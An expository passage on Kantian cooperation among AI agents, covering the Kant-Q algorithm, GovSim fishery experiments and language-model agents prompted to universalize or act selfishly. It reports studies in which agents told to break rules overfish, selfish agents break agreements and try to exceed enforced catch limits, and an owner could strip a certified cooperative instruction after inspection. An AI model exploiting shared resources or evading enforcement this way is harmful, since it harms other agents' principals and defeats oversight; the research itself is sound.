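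Certification matters most where behaviour is hard to observe. If nobody can measure effort, the other agents cannot count cooperators or retaliate against a free rider, so they would have to judge an agent by how it is built. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues gave agents a cooperative disposition through a passage in their instructions, and they suggest that such a passage would be easy to verify. But an owner can delete it after the inspection, so a useful certificate would also have to show that the agent now running is the one that passed.

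## A learning algorithm built on the Kantian rule

The agents in the examples so far know their payoffs and can calculate the best common action. Many software agents have to learn their payoffs by trial and error. With most learning algorithms, they treat the other agents as part of the environment, as a Nash optimizer does. In *Kant-Q*, Rishi Bharadwaj, Sujit Gujar and Yadati Narahari change one step of a standard algorithm so that agents learn the Kantian action.

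### Q-learning with one agent

The standard algorithm is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for every action in every state (a situation the agent can be in). The Q-value estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one round later and 0.81 if two rounds later, so a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

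Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and ends up in state s′. It then replaces Q(s, a) with

(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where γ is the discount factor and "max" picks the highest Q-value in the new state. The square brackets contain the value that the latest step suggests, and the step size α determines how far the agent moves toward it. If the old value is 8, the reward is 3 and the best value in the new state is 10, the latest step suggests 3 + 9 = 12. With a step size of 0.5, the agent changes the entry from 8 to 10.

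The agent also has to try actions that look bad, in case its estimates are wrong. A common method is to pick an action at random with probability ε and otherwise take the one with the highest Q-value. If a single agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate, its Q-values converge to the true values.

### Several agents learning at once

A Markov game extends this to several agents, whose combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The game is symmetric if permuting the agents' actions permutes their rewards in the same way, so rewards don't depend on the agents' identities. Kant-Q also requires all agents to observe the same state, such as the amount of fish in a lake.

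Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes the environment contains no other adaptive agents. If two Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating may earn one of them 3 in one round and 0 in the next because the other has switched to defecting, so the value each is estimating changes while it learns.

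The Friend-Q algorithm avoids this by keeping a value for every combination of actions and assuming that the others will help bring about the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so both defect. Kant-Q also looks for the best combination, but considers only those in which every agent takes the same action. That rules out exploiting the other agent and leaves mutual cooperation as the best option.

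### Updating only when all agents match

A Kant-Q agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and common action. Each entry estimates what the agent would earn if everyone took that action now and the best common actions afterwards. After each step, the agent observes its own reward, the next state and a match signal, which is 1 if every agent took the same action and 0 otherwise. It never sees the others' rewards, individual actions or tables.

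The agent applies the ordinary Q-learning update if the signal is 1 and changes nothing if it is 0. In the experiments, the step size for the nth update of an entry is 1/n^0.7. The first update therefore replaces the initial value, the tenth moves the entry about 20% of the way to its target, and the hundredth moves it about 4%.

This turns the problem into a one-agent problem. When everyone has taken action a, an agent's expected reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and a, not on what the others have learned so far. The agent could have obtained the same data by choosing the whole group's action itself. The other agents affect how often it updates each entry, but not the value that the entry approaches.

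In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating together forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting together once and then returning to cooperation is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. A Kant-Q agent should learn these values whatever the two agents did in the previous round.

### What the theorems guarantee

The existence theorem follows from the one-agent problem. A single agent with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 always has a best policy that doesn't randomize. When the agent's choice sets every player's action, that policy is a simple Kantian equilibrium, so every symmetric Markov game that meets these conditions has one.

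Under the convergence theorem, every agent's table approaches the same limit with probability 1, and taking the highest-valued action in that limit is a simple Kantian equilibrium. The main condition is that the step sizes for each entry sum to infinity, so that the agent can correct any initial error, while their squares have a finite sum, so that random noise fades. A step size of 1/n^0.7 meets both requirements as long as matched updates never stop for any entry. Unending matched updates are a strong condition, because they require every agent to keep taking every action at the same time as all the others.

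Agents whose tables converge can still fail to coordinate if two common actions are equally good, such as investing 4 or 5 whole tokens in the commons game. Small errors in the agents' estimates could keep changing which of the two each agent ranks higher, and these changes could differ between agents. *Kant-Q* proves that the agents settle on one action in finite time only if the best common action is unique in every state.

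The efficiency results are narrower, covering only games with a single state and comparing only outcomes in which nobody randomizes. Pareto efficiency follows from Roemer's result for strictly monotone games. The guarantee that each agent earns more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it also requires the common payoff to keep rising toward one end of the range of actions. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but the public good and commons games do not, because their best common actions lie in the middle of the range. Neither result covers a fishery whose state changes from month to month.

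### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

In the first experiment, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and the state is the pair of actions from the previous round. Their tables start with different random values between 0 and 1. For 300,000 steps, each agent explores independently by choosing at random half the time. In all five runs, both Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate in every state, and their values ended within 0.002 of the correct ones. Ordinary Q-learners and Friend-Q agents learned to defect in every state. Q-learners that received the team's average reward cooperated, as expected from the earlier comparison with shared rewards.

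Ordinary Q-learners do not defect in every prisoner's dilemma, however. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study two Q-learners that share one table. They prove that if its initial values are optimistic enough, the learners can move from constant defection to a policy known as Pavlov, which cooperates after any round in which both did the same thing and defects otherwise. For Pavlov to be stable, the discount factor has to exceed

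(5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1

with the payoffs used here, which is impossible. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, any discount factor above 0.5 would be enough. Even Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds cooperate some of the time when the gains from cooperation are large, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). The defection of the ordinary learners in the Kant-Q experiment therefore owes something to the choice of payoffs.

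Policies such as Pavlov or tit-for-tat could offer more than Kant-Q learns. Under tit-for-tat, each agent copies the other's last action, so after a round in which only one agent defected, the two agents act differently. Kant-Q has no entry for agents acting differently because it universalizes actions rather than policies. Extending it to policies remains an open problem.

### The fishery

The second experiment uses a fishery from GovSim, a test environment for language models that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. With five agents, the lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent asks for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tons. If there is enough fish, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise, each ton goes to a randomly chosen agent that still wants more, until the lake is empty.

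If fewer than five tons remain after the harvest, the lake collapses for good. Otherwise, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. Five agents can therefore take 10 tons each from a full lake, leave 50, and start the next month with 100 again. The tonnages grow in proportion to the number of agents, so 200 agents start with 4,000 tons. The stock is a whole number of tons per agent, which gives 11 possible states for any number of agents.

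The agents train for a million steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and then fish for 12 months from a full lake. Equality in the table is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' catches, so 1 means all catches are the same.

| Agents | Learning method | Months survived | Average catch (tons) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
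| 5 | Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Friend-Q | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Team reward, ε = 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | Team reward, ε = 0.1 | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 1 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 200 | Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 200 | Team reward, ε = 0.5 | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |
| 200 | Team reward, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0.74 |

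With shared exploration, Kant-Q found the best common policy in every run. Five agents with a team reward came close to the same total catch when they explored only 10% of the time, but they divided it unequally. As in the commons game, the shared reward gave them no reason to prefer an equal split.

When the same agents explored half the time, they learned to ask for almost nothing. Each agent had probably learned to compensate for the others' random fishing, which stopped when training ended. A random request averages 21.25 tons, so the other four agents' random requests alone came to about 42.5 tons a month, close to the 50 tons that a full lake can replace.

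Even the Kantian policy is suboptimal for a 12-month year. The agents learned it for a lake they would fish forever, so they leave 50 tons behind in December. If all five asked for 20 tons in the last month, each would finish with 130 tons instead of 120.

### The common seed

Kant-Q's success in the fishery depends on shared exploration. Before training, the agents agree on a seed, a number that starts a random number generator. Each agent runs its own copy of the generator and takes the action it produces, so all the agents try the same random action at every step without communicating. After training, they stop exploring and take their highest-valued actions.

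Without a common seed, agents almost never all try the same unpopular action at once. If each of five agents explores half the time and has eight actions, the probability that they all pick a given action that none of them currently favours is (1/16)⁵, about one in a million. Training lasts only a million steps, spread across all the states. With 200 agents, the probability is about 1 in 10²⁴⁰.

With the seed, *Kant-Q* proves that the training time needed grows very slowly with the number of agents. But an agent whose generator started from the wrong seed would match the others in only one step in eight. With three such agents, each with a different wrong seed, all the agents would match in only one step in 512.

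Shared exploration also makes the match signal redundant during training, because the signal is always 1. An ordinary Q-learner following the same shared draws would make the same updates and learn the same policy. The experiments did not test this, because their ordinary learners all explored independently. The fishery results are therefore evidence for coordinated exploration more than for the match signal. The prisoner's dilemma is a better test of the signal, because Kant-Q learned to cooperate there even though the agents explored separately.

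### A truthful match signal

When agents explore separately, someone has to compare all their actions and report honestly whether they matched. A platform that hosts the agents could do this, but agents with different owners might have no one they all trust.

If the signal is stuck at 0, a Kant-Q agent never learns. If it is stuck at 1, the agent updates after every step and becomes an ordinary Q-learner, which defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Smaller errors can also lead to defection. If a share f of the updates for each action comes from rounds in which the other agent did the opposite, cooperating appears to bring 3 − 3f per round and defecting 1 + 4f. The agent learns to defect once f exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

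### A defector in the prisoner's dilemma

*Kant-Q* acknowledges that its agents can be exploited, but reports no experiment with an exploiter. The algorithm does not detect or punish defectors, unlike the retaliating learner in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019). Kant-Q's update rule is simple enough that we can work out what would happen if it faced an exploiter.

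Suppose a Kant-Q agent trains from the start with an agent that always defects. Whenever the learner cooperates, the actions differ and it learns nothing, so its value for cooperation stays at the initial level, between 0 and 1. The first time both defect in a state, the learner replaces its value for defecting there with 1 plus the discounted value of the next state. This new value is at least as high as any initial value for cooperation, and it then rises toward 10. The learner ends up defecting and earns 1 per round, the best it can do against this opponent.

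The learner gets there only because the initial values in its table were low. If its values for cooperation had started at 20 in every state, the value for defecting would have approached 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and the learner would have cooperated forever and earned nothing. The convergence theorem allows such a start, and programmers often choose high initial values to encourage an agent to explore.

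Suppose the defector replaces one of two Kant-Q agents after they have finished training. The remaining agent values cooperating at 30 and defecting at 28, so it cooperates. Because the two actions do not match, its table does not change, and it cooperates again. It earns 0 in every round while the defector earns 5.

Further exploration would not help the agent. If it defected at random, both agents would be defecting, and the signal would correctly indicate a match. The agent would then update its value for defecting toward 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, the value it already has. This calculation assumes that everyone will go back to cooperating in the next round, and nothing in the agent's experience with the defector can correct that assumption.

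An opponent that cooperates only during training gets the same result. Suppose the opponent is an ordinary Q-learner that explores half the time, so that it cooperates in at least a quarter of all rounds. The proof of convergence requires matched updates for both actions, but the opponent doesn't have to use Kant-Q. The Kant-Q agent therefore learns its usual values of 30 and 28, while the opponent learns that defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating. When exploration ends, the opponent earns 5 per round, compared with 1 for the agent that defected from the start.

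### Intruders in the fishery

An intruder's gain in the fishery depends on how the other agents respond to a shrinking stock. Solving the one-agent problem shows that a trained Kant-Q agent requests 10 tons when the lake holds 18 or 20 tons per agent, 5 tons at 14 or 16, and nothing at 12 or less. It requests less at low stocks because the Kantian rule assumes that the other agents will also let the lake recover.

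Suppose a greedy agent that asks for 50 tons every month replaces one of the five trained agents. In the first month, it takes 50 tons and the other four take 40 in total, leaving 10, which then double to 20. In the second month, the other four ask for nothing, and the greedy agent takes all 20 and destroys the lake. It finishes with 70 tons, 50 fewer than if it had followed the Kantian policy.

A more patient intruder could take 10 tons a month for 11 months and ask for 50 in the last. It would finish with 160 tons, and the others would still get their 120, because the intruder would take only fish they were going to leave behind.

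Neither of these is a Nash optimizer. The best response to the trained agents is to take 30 tons in each of the first 11 months and 50 in the last. The first harvest leaves 30 tons in the lake, which double to 60, or 12 per agent, and at that level the other four stop fishing. Each month until the last, the intruder then takes 30 tons and the remaining 30 double to 60 again.

| The fifth agent | Its catch | Each other agent's catch |
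|---|---|---|
| Follows the Kantian policy | 120 | 120 |
| Asks for 50 every month | 70 | 10 |
| Asks for 10, then 50 in the last month | 160 | 120 |
| Asks for 30, then 50 in the last month | 380 | 10 |

The Nash optimizer catches more than three times its Kantian share by keeping the lake's fish stock just low enough that nobody else will fish. This resembles what happened under the whole-group test in the commons game, where Kantian agents kept pulling back to make room for the free rider. Someone who checked only whether the lake survived would see no problem before the final month.

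A designer who tested the group only with the greedy agent would wrongly conclude that nobody has a reason to drop the rule, because that agent earns less than a cooperator. If the greedy agent had been present throughout training, the others would have received matched updates only for requests of 50 tons and would have learned to ask for 50. The lake would then collapse in the first month, and each agent would receive an average of 20 tons.

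In a group of 200, the greedy agent is a Nash optimizer. No request can exceed 50 tons, and the lake is now large enough to meet a request of that size every month, so by always asking for 50 the agent catches 600 tons in a year, the most any agent could. The other 199 catch 90 tons each instead of 120. Most of that loss comes from rounding, because the greedy agent's extra 40 tons leave 9.8 tons per agent after the first harvest, which the fishery rounds down to 9.

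### Testing with a best response

To find out how exposed a group is, a designer can freeze the trained agents and train a new agent against them. Because the other agents no longer change, the new agent faces a one-agent problem and can use standard learning methods. Littman did this with a simple soccer game. Policies trained with ordinary Q-learning won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent, but none against an opponent trained to beat them. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the same approach in much larger games, including chess and Go. In the fishery, the new agent would have to observe the month to learn to take more at the end.

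A test with a trained intruder may still miss some of the harm. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) tested teams of six agents that either claim or yield a resource, part of which is wasted if several claim it at once. The defending agents had learned to contest free riders. When a contested unit lost 90% of its value, a free rider trained to maximize its own total took about 1.2 times its fair share of what the team received, while a script that always claimed took 3.9 times. The trained free rider had learned to claim almost only in the last quarter of each episode, much like the patient fisher.

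These figures measure shares, so the script may have taken a larger part of a smaller total. Savcı reports the worse of the two results because an intruder that ignores its own losses can hurt a group in ways that a Nash optimizer would avoid. The designer of a Kant-Q fishery would need both tests and both columns of the table, since the greedy agent and the Nash optimizer each leave the others with 10 tons, but only the Nash optimizer profits from it.

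*Kant-Q* suggests testing whether the other agents are Kantian and switching to a best response if they are not. The match signal could be the start of such a test. Trained agents always match, so the four cooperators would know after the first month that someone had asked for a different amount. They would not know which agent it was, or whether it had asked for too much or too little. The warning would come too late against the intruder that waits until the last month.

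## Language-model agents asked to universalize

Kant-Q agents need hundreds of thousands of rounds to find the best common action. With a language model, a designer can ask the agent to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Several research groups have tried this, mostly in the fishery that Kant-Q borrowed from GovSim, and another group instead trained a model on moral preferences. The right prompt clearly changes what the models do, but it is much less clear that a model that cooperates after reading it is following the Kantian rule. Researchers have also hardly begun to measure how much a best-responding opponent could gain from such a model.

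### One sentence about everyone

Piatti and colleagues have five copies of the same model share the lake. Each copy chooses its catch privately, and then all five see the catches and discuss them. The researchers instruct each agent to optimize its own income over many months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but involve shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners polluting a river. Most of the 15 models, all from May 2024 or earlier, used up the resource in the first month or two. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for all 12 months in only 53% of its runs.

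The universalization prompt adds one sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, the sentence says that the lake will shrink next month if everyone catches more than a stated number of tons. The program recalculates the number every month, and for a full lake it is 10 tons.

On average, this sentence lengthened survival by four months and raised each agent's total by 29 units of the resource. The effect differed widely between models and stories:

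| Model | Months survived at the lake, without and with the sentence | Months survived on the pasture, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1, 12 | 1, 10.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1, 12 | 1, 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1, 12 | 1, 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4, 8 | 1, 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12, 12 | 6.6, 12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An agent that worked out the best common action would find the same answer at the lake and on the pasture. But the universalizing sentence took Llama-3-70B from complete failure to complete success at the lake and brought no improvement on the pasture. In the river story, which also has two quantities to track, the sentence again took Llama-3-70B from 1 month to 12. That counts against Piatti and colleagues' suggestion that the pasture is harder because agents have to track both sheep and grass. The pasture version of the sentence is clumsily worded, and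 that alone may explain why it didn't help.

Survival is also a poor measure of whether agents follow the rule. The fish stock survived in every GPT-4o run, with or without the sentence, but adding the sentence raised each agent's annual catch from 71 tons to 117, close to the 120 that *Kant-Q* agents reach. Stating the number stopped some models from overfishing and told an overcautious one how much it could safely take.

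*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and largely confirmed the original results. The clearest case was GPT-4o-mini, a small model not in the original study. Without the universalization sentence, its agents emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each. With the sentence, each of the five agents caught exactly 120 tons.

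GPT-4-turbo agents, however, reached 120 tons each without the sentence, and DeepSeek-V3 agents reached 119.4. These agents took the Kantian action although nobody had asked them to universalize. Curvo and colleagues also turned the fishery into a shared house where agents must remove trash, keeping the arithmetic the same. Five models that had emptied the lake within two months kept the house livable for all 12 months in every run, with no universalizing prompt. Some of the agents discussed taking turns, which none had done as fishers. They may have learned this from texts about household chores.

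### The principle or the number?

GovSim's sentence states the largest catch that the lake can sustain if every agent takes the same amount. The agent can therefore skip most of the reasoning that universalizing requires and only has to keep its catch at that number.

The sentence doesn't include an instruction to do so, either. It states a fact about the lake, which would be just as useful to a Nash optimizer whose payoff depended on next year's catch. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they could not foresee the long-term effects of greedy choices. In separate tests, models that were better at calculating the sustainable limit, assuming everyone caught the same amount, also tended to survive longer in the simulation. If the models failed because they couldn't do the arithmetic, supplying the answer would help an agent with any decision rule.

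*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, 2026) tested this explanation on small open models. Universalization again improved the results, but further analysis traced most of the improvement to the numbers in the prompt rather than the principle. When the study tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

Newer models may have less need for a prompt that states a numerical limit. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) tried universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction and a "veil of ignorance" prompt. Older models benefited a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones, including Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, coped better when the limit was only implied. This is better evidence for universalizing than the original experiment gave, because a model that reads only the principle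 has to work out the limit itself. But the newer models may also have become better at managing a lake for their own benefit. Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained to reason did better in this environment than general-purpose models of similar size, which fits either explanation.

### Kantian prompts and shared computing power

*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* gets closer to Roemer's theory. It studies a tragedy of the commons among agents that run on the same limited hardware. Some agents maximize their own payoffs, while others are prompted with various formulations of the Kantian principle. The experiment tests whether adding Kantian agents improves the strategies and payoffs.

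The study concludes that language models can reproduce Kantian reasoning, with several qualifications, and that this may be useful in practice. But the results depend on how the prompt specifies the Kantian agent. The calculations for mixed groups suggest a possible reason. The study describes a Kantian agent as one that considers what would happen if "relevant others" followed the same rule, but the model has to decide who those others are. In the earlier commons game, Kantian agents that met a Nash optimizer either kept investing or gradually withdrew altogether, depending on whom they counted as relevant, even though all of them were asking what everyone should do.

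In some cases, weaker models appeared more effective than stronger ones, possibly because a weaker model applies the instruction literally and keeps to its share, while a stronger one infers that the payoff maximizers won't do the same and adjusts to them. Alternatively, the weaker model may request too little, which looks cooperative in a commons because it leaves more for the others. These explanations imply opposite advice about which model to deploy, so a designer would want to compare each agent's payoff with the group's total.

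### Training on homo moralis

A model's other instructions can weaken the effect of a preference stated in a prompt. Lu and colleagues tried to train the preference into the weights instead. They started from GPT-4o, which cooperated too much in their games and hardly responded when the payoffs changed. They calculated the best strategies for a purely self-interested player and for a *homo moralis*, an agent that gives some weight to what it would earn if the other player acted likewise. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on each set of strategies and the reasoning behind it.

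The games were a trust game, an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. The fine-tuned models played more consistently than the original model and followed the preferences they had been trained on more closely.

The sequential prisoner's dilemma is a good choice because a *homo moralis* has some defence against a defector in it. Suppose the agent always cooperates when it moves first. If both players followed its strategy, neither would ever face an opening defection, so its response to one would not affect the payoff it imagines in that case. Defecting in return would raise its actual payoff, so a *homo moralis* that gives any weight to its actual payoff will answer defection with defection. It can still lose when it moves first and the other player exploits its cooperation.

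Lu and colleagues also tested the models outside the training games. In a dilemma about self-driving cars, both fine-tuned models favoured cars that would save the most lives. The self-interested model became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk. The moral model's answer stayed the same whoever was in the car, as one would expect of an agent that universalizes.

The other test was a market with two sellers, in which the prompt encouraged either collusion or competition.

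| Model | Price when the prompt encourages collusion | Price when the prompt encourages competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Highest, close to monopoly | Slightly above Nash |
| Self-interested | Moderately above Nash | Nash |
| Moral | Lowest, but above Nash | Well below Nash |

Customers would like the moral model best. But a *homo moralis* should charge more than a Nash optimizer, because each seller earns more if both raise their prices. In the earlier example of two firms, where each sells 10 units minus its own price plus half the other's, two firms with degree of morality κ would charge

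10/(1.5 − 0.5κ)

The price is 6.67 at κ = 0, which is the Nash price, and rises to 8 at κ = 0.5 and 10 at κ = 1. The moral model's price moved in the opposite direction under the competitive prompt, and even under the collusive prompt it charged less than the self-interested model.

The model may have counted the customers among "everyone", or it may have learned from the training examples to be fair and applied this to prices. A company could reasonably want either, but neither is the formula that produced the training data, so an owner who used that formula to predict prices would have been wrong about their direction.

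### Models that nobody asked to universalize

A language model without a Kantian prompt is not necessarily a Nash optimizer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. When all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 to its contributor, so a Nash optimizer would contribute nothing if the game lasted a single round. If everyone contributes one more token, each agent gets 1.6 back, so a Kantian agent contributes all 20.

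Before contributing, the agents also chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. The agents couldn't talk, and their names changed every round, so they couldn't build reputations. The prompts didn't suggest any goal.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices that were 5 tokens or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
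| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models (the bottom five rows) contributed 48% of their tokens on average, compared with 94% for Llama-3.3-70B. People in the experiment on which the game is based contributed 18.3 tokens. However, o3-mini contributed more on average when it used more reasoning effort, even though it chose to free ride much more often at the highest setting than at the lowest.

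These results seem to conflict with those of van Erven and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were better at preserving the lake. The incentives probably explain the difference. An agent that empties the lake loses its own future income, and the others can see what it took and respond. In the public goods game, an agent earns more in every round by keeping its tokens. A model that became better at finding its own best action would therefore preserve the lake better but contribute less to the public good, while one that became better at universalizing would improve at both. Together, the findings suggest that training these models to reason brought them closer to Nash optimization.

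Later studies found similar results. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason first. Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight five models give to the group's total payoff when their prompts don't mention it. They fitted the weight λ to each model's choices in prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, allowing for some randomness. The estimate was about 4.1 for GPT-4o but close to zero for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, as expected of agents that care only about their own payoffs.

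GPT-4o is therefore an unusual model, and much of the evidence on universalizing comes from it. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was already cooperative, and their training made it more consistent. It is not yet known whether the same method works on a model that starts out defecting.

### Selfish and prosocial instructions

Huang and colleagues then prompted agents running on the same five models to maximize either their own payoff (selfish agents) or the group's total (prosocial agents). The prosocial prompt puts a shared reward into words and doesn't instruct the agent to universalize. But in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma it leads to the same action as the Kantian rule, and the experiments show how much a short instruction can change an agent's behavior.

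In one set of games, players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and whether to make a high or low effort. Contracts cannot depend on effort because it is unobservable. The table gives the average efficiency of the five models in the prisoner's dilemma version, where 100 is the best possible score for the group.

| Instruction | No agreement | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
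| Selfish | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| None | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Prosocial | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

A change of instruction took the models almost from one end of the scale to the other.

The middle row, for models without an instruction, is more surprising. These models nearly always failed to cooperate when they couldn't talk, but they mostly kept agreements they had negotiated, even though the prompt told them that nobody would enforce them. A Nash optimizer would have ignored such agreements. So a λ near zero describes how these models play when they can't talk, and does not show that they would exploit a partner after making a promise. Most of the models with selfish instructions did break their agreements.

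Selfish agents also tried to break enforced contracts. In a version of the fishery where a program cut every catch to the agreed limit, they still tried to take more in 28% of rounds, compared with 39% when the limit was only a promise.

### One greedy agent in the group

Piatti and colleagues tested how one uncooperative agent affects an established group. Four copies of GPT-4o, instructed to care about their village and its people, shared the resource for three months. A fifth copy then joined them, with instructions to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish would be left. The original four did not have the universalization prompt.

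The next table compares these groups with ordinary groups of five GPT-4o agents.

| Setting | Months survived, ordinary group and with newcomer | Average gain, ordinary group and with newcomer | Equality, ordinary group and with newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 12, 12 | 71, 81 | 98, 86 |
| Pasture | 6.6, 4.4 | 58, 12 | 95, 87 |
| River | 9.2, 3.4 | 69, 12 | 91, 43 |

The newcomer did serious damage on the pasture and at the river. The lake survived all five runs, and the average catch was higher than in the ordinary group, though the catch varied a lot between runs. The residents had probably been leaving fish they could safely have caught, as GPT-4o usually did, and the newcomer took some of those fish.

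In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe in detail, the newcomer began with a large catch, discussed it with the residents and then cut back to their level. This is encouraging if the worry is a badly instructed agent. But a Nash optimizer would have cut back only if that raised its own payoff, and the newcomer was a copy of the only model that showed a clear inclination to cooperate in Huang and colleagues' tests. The run is therefore weak evidence about how an agent that can't be talked out of free riding would behave.

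Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in the lake scenario, again without the universalization prompt. The disruptive model was GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes when it isn't given a limit.

| Group | Months survived | Average catch (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119.4 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 24.0 |
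| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo are almost indistinguishable when each plays only with its own copies, so a test on identical agents would miss the difference that appears when one companion overfishes. In that case, the DeepSeek group lasted the whole year, while the GPT-4-turbo group's lake collapsed in about the fourth month.

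GPT-4o-mini was not strictly a free rider either. In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent pointed out that the lake could not support catches of 20 tons each, and GPT-4o-mini corrected its mistake by agreeing to take 10 if the others did. When the stock ran low, the stronger models took less than their share to save the lake. An agent that overfished on purpose could have exploited this restraint.

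Huang and colleagues used agents with openly selfish instructions and varied the group's makeup in six steps, from fully selfish to fully prosocial. Averaged over all models and contracts, the fully prosocial groups kept their fishery going about four months longer. However, the selfish agents were language models following a prompt and had not been trained against the particular agents they met.

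### Telling the rule from its imitations

A Kantian agent would take 10 tons from a full lake, but so would an agent that follows the number in its prompt, one that maximizes the group's catch and shares it equally, or one that keeps to a quota it agreed to in conversation. An agent's own explanation isn't enough to tell which kind it is, since any of them could write a paragraph about what would happen if everyone overfished.

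Researchers can separate some of them by changing the game. If the agents knew that the twelfth month was the last, for example, a Kantian agent would want everyone to take 20 tons in it, while an agent that obeys the prompt would still take 10. Choices across many games would be more informative. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes fitting standard utility functions, including one with Kantian universalizability, to a model's choices in games that people have also played. An evaluator can then use the fitted function to predict what the model will do under new payoffs. This prediction matters because a model can behave differently in a new setting. Lu and colleagues' moral model looked like a *homo moralis* in the training games but not when it set prices in their market.

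The distinction also affects how much a free rider can gain. Suppose four agents take exactly the limit that GovSim's sentence gives them, rounded down to whole tons, and react to nothing else. The fifth is a Nash optimizer that knows the year ends after 12 months. Its best plan is to take 11 tons in the first month, which leaves 98 tons in the lake after the fish reproduce and lowers the others' limit to 9 tons each. It then takes 13 tons a month, which shrinks the lake no further, until the last month, when it takes the remaining 62. It finishes with 203 tons and the others with 109 each.

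The same kind of optimizer would catch 380 tons against four trained Kant-Q agents, which stop fishing when the stock falls. Agents that obey the sentence keep fishing and only reduce their catch in proportion to the stock, so the optimizer gains little by keeping the stock low. Most of its advantage comes from the last month.

Real language-model agents would also talk to the optimizer, and they might punish it, believe its excuses or abandon the limit. A researcher could measure their exposure by running the earlier best-response test on a group with a Kantian prompt and letting the fifth agent also learn what to tell the others.
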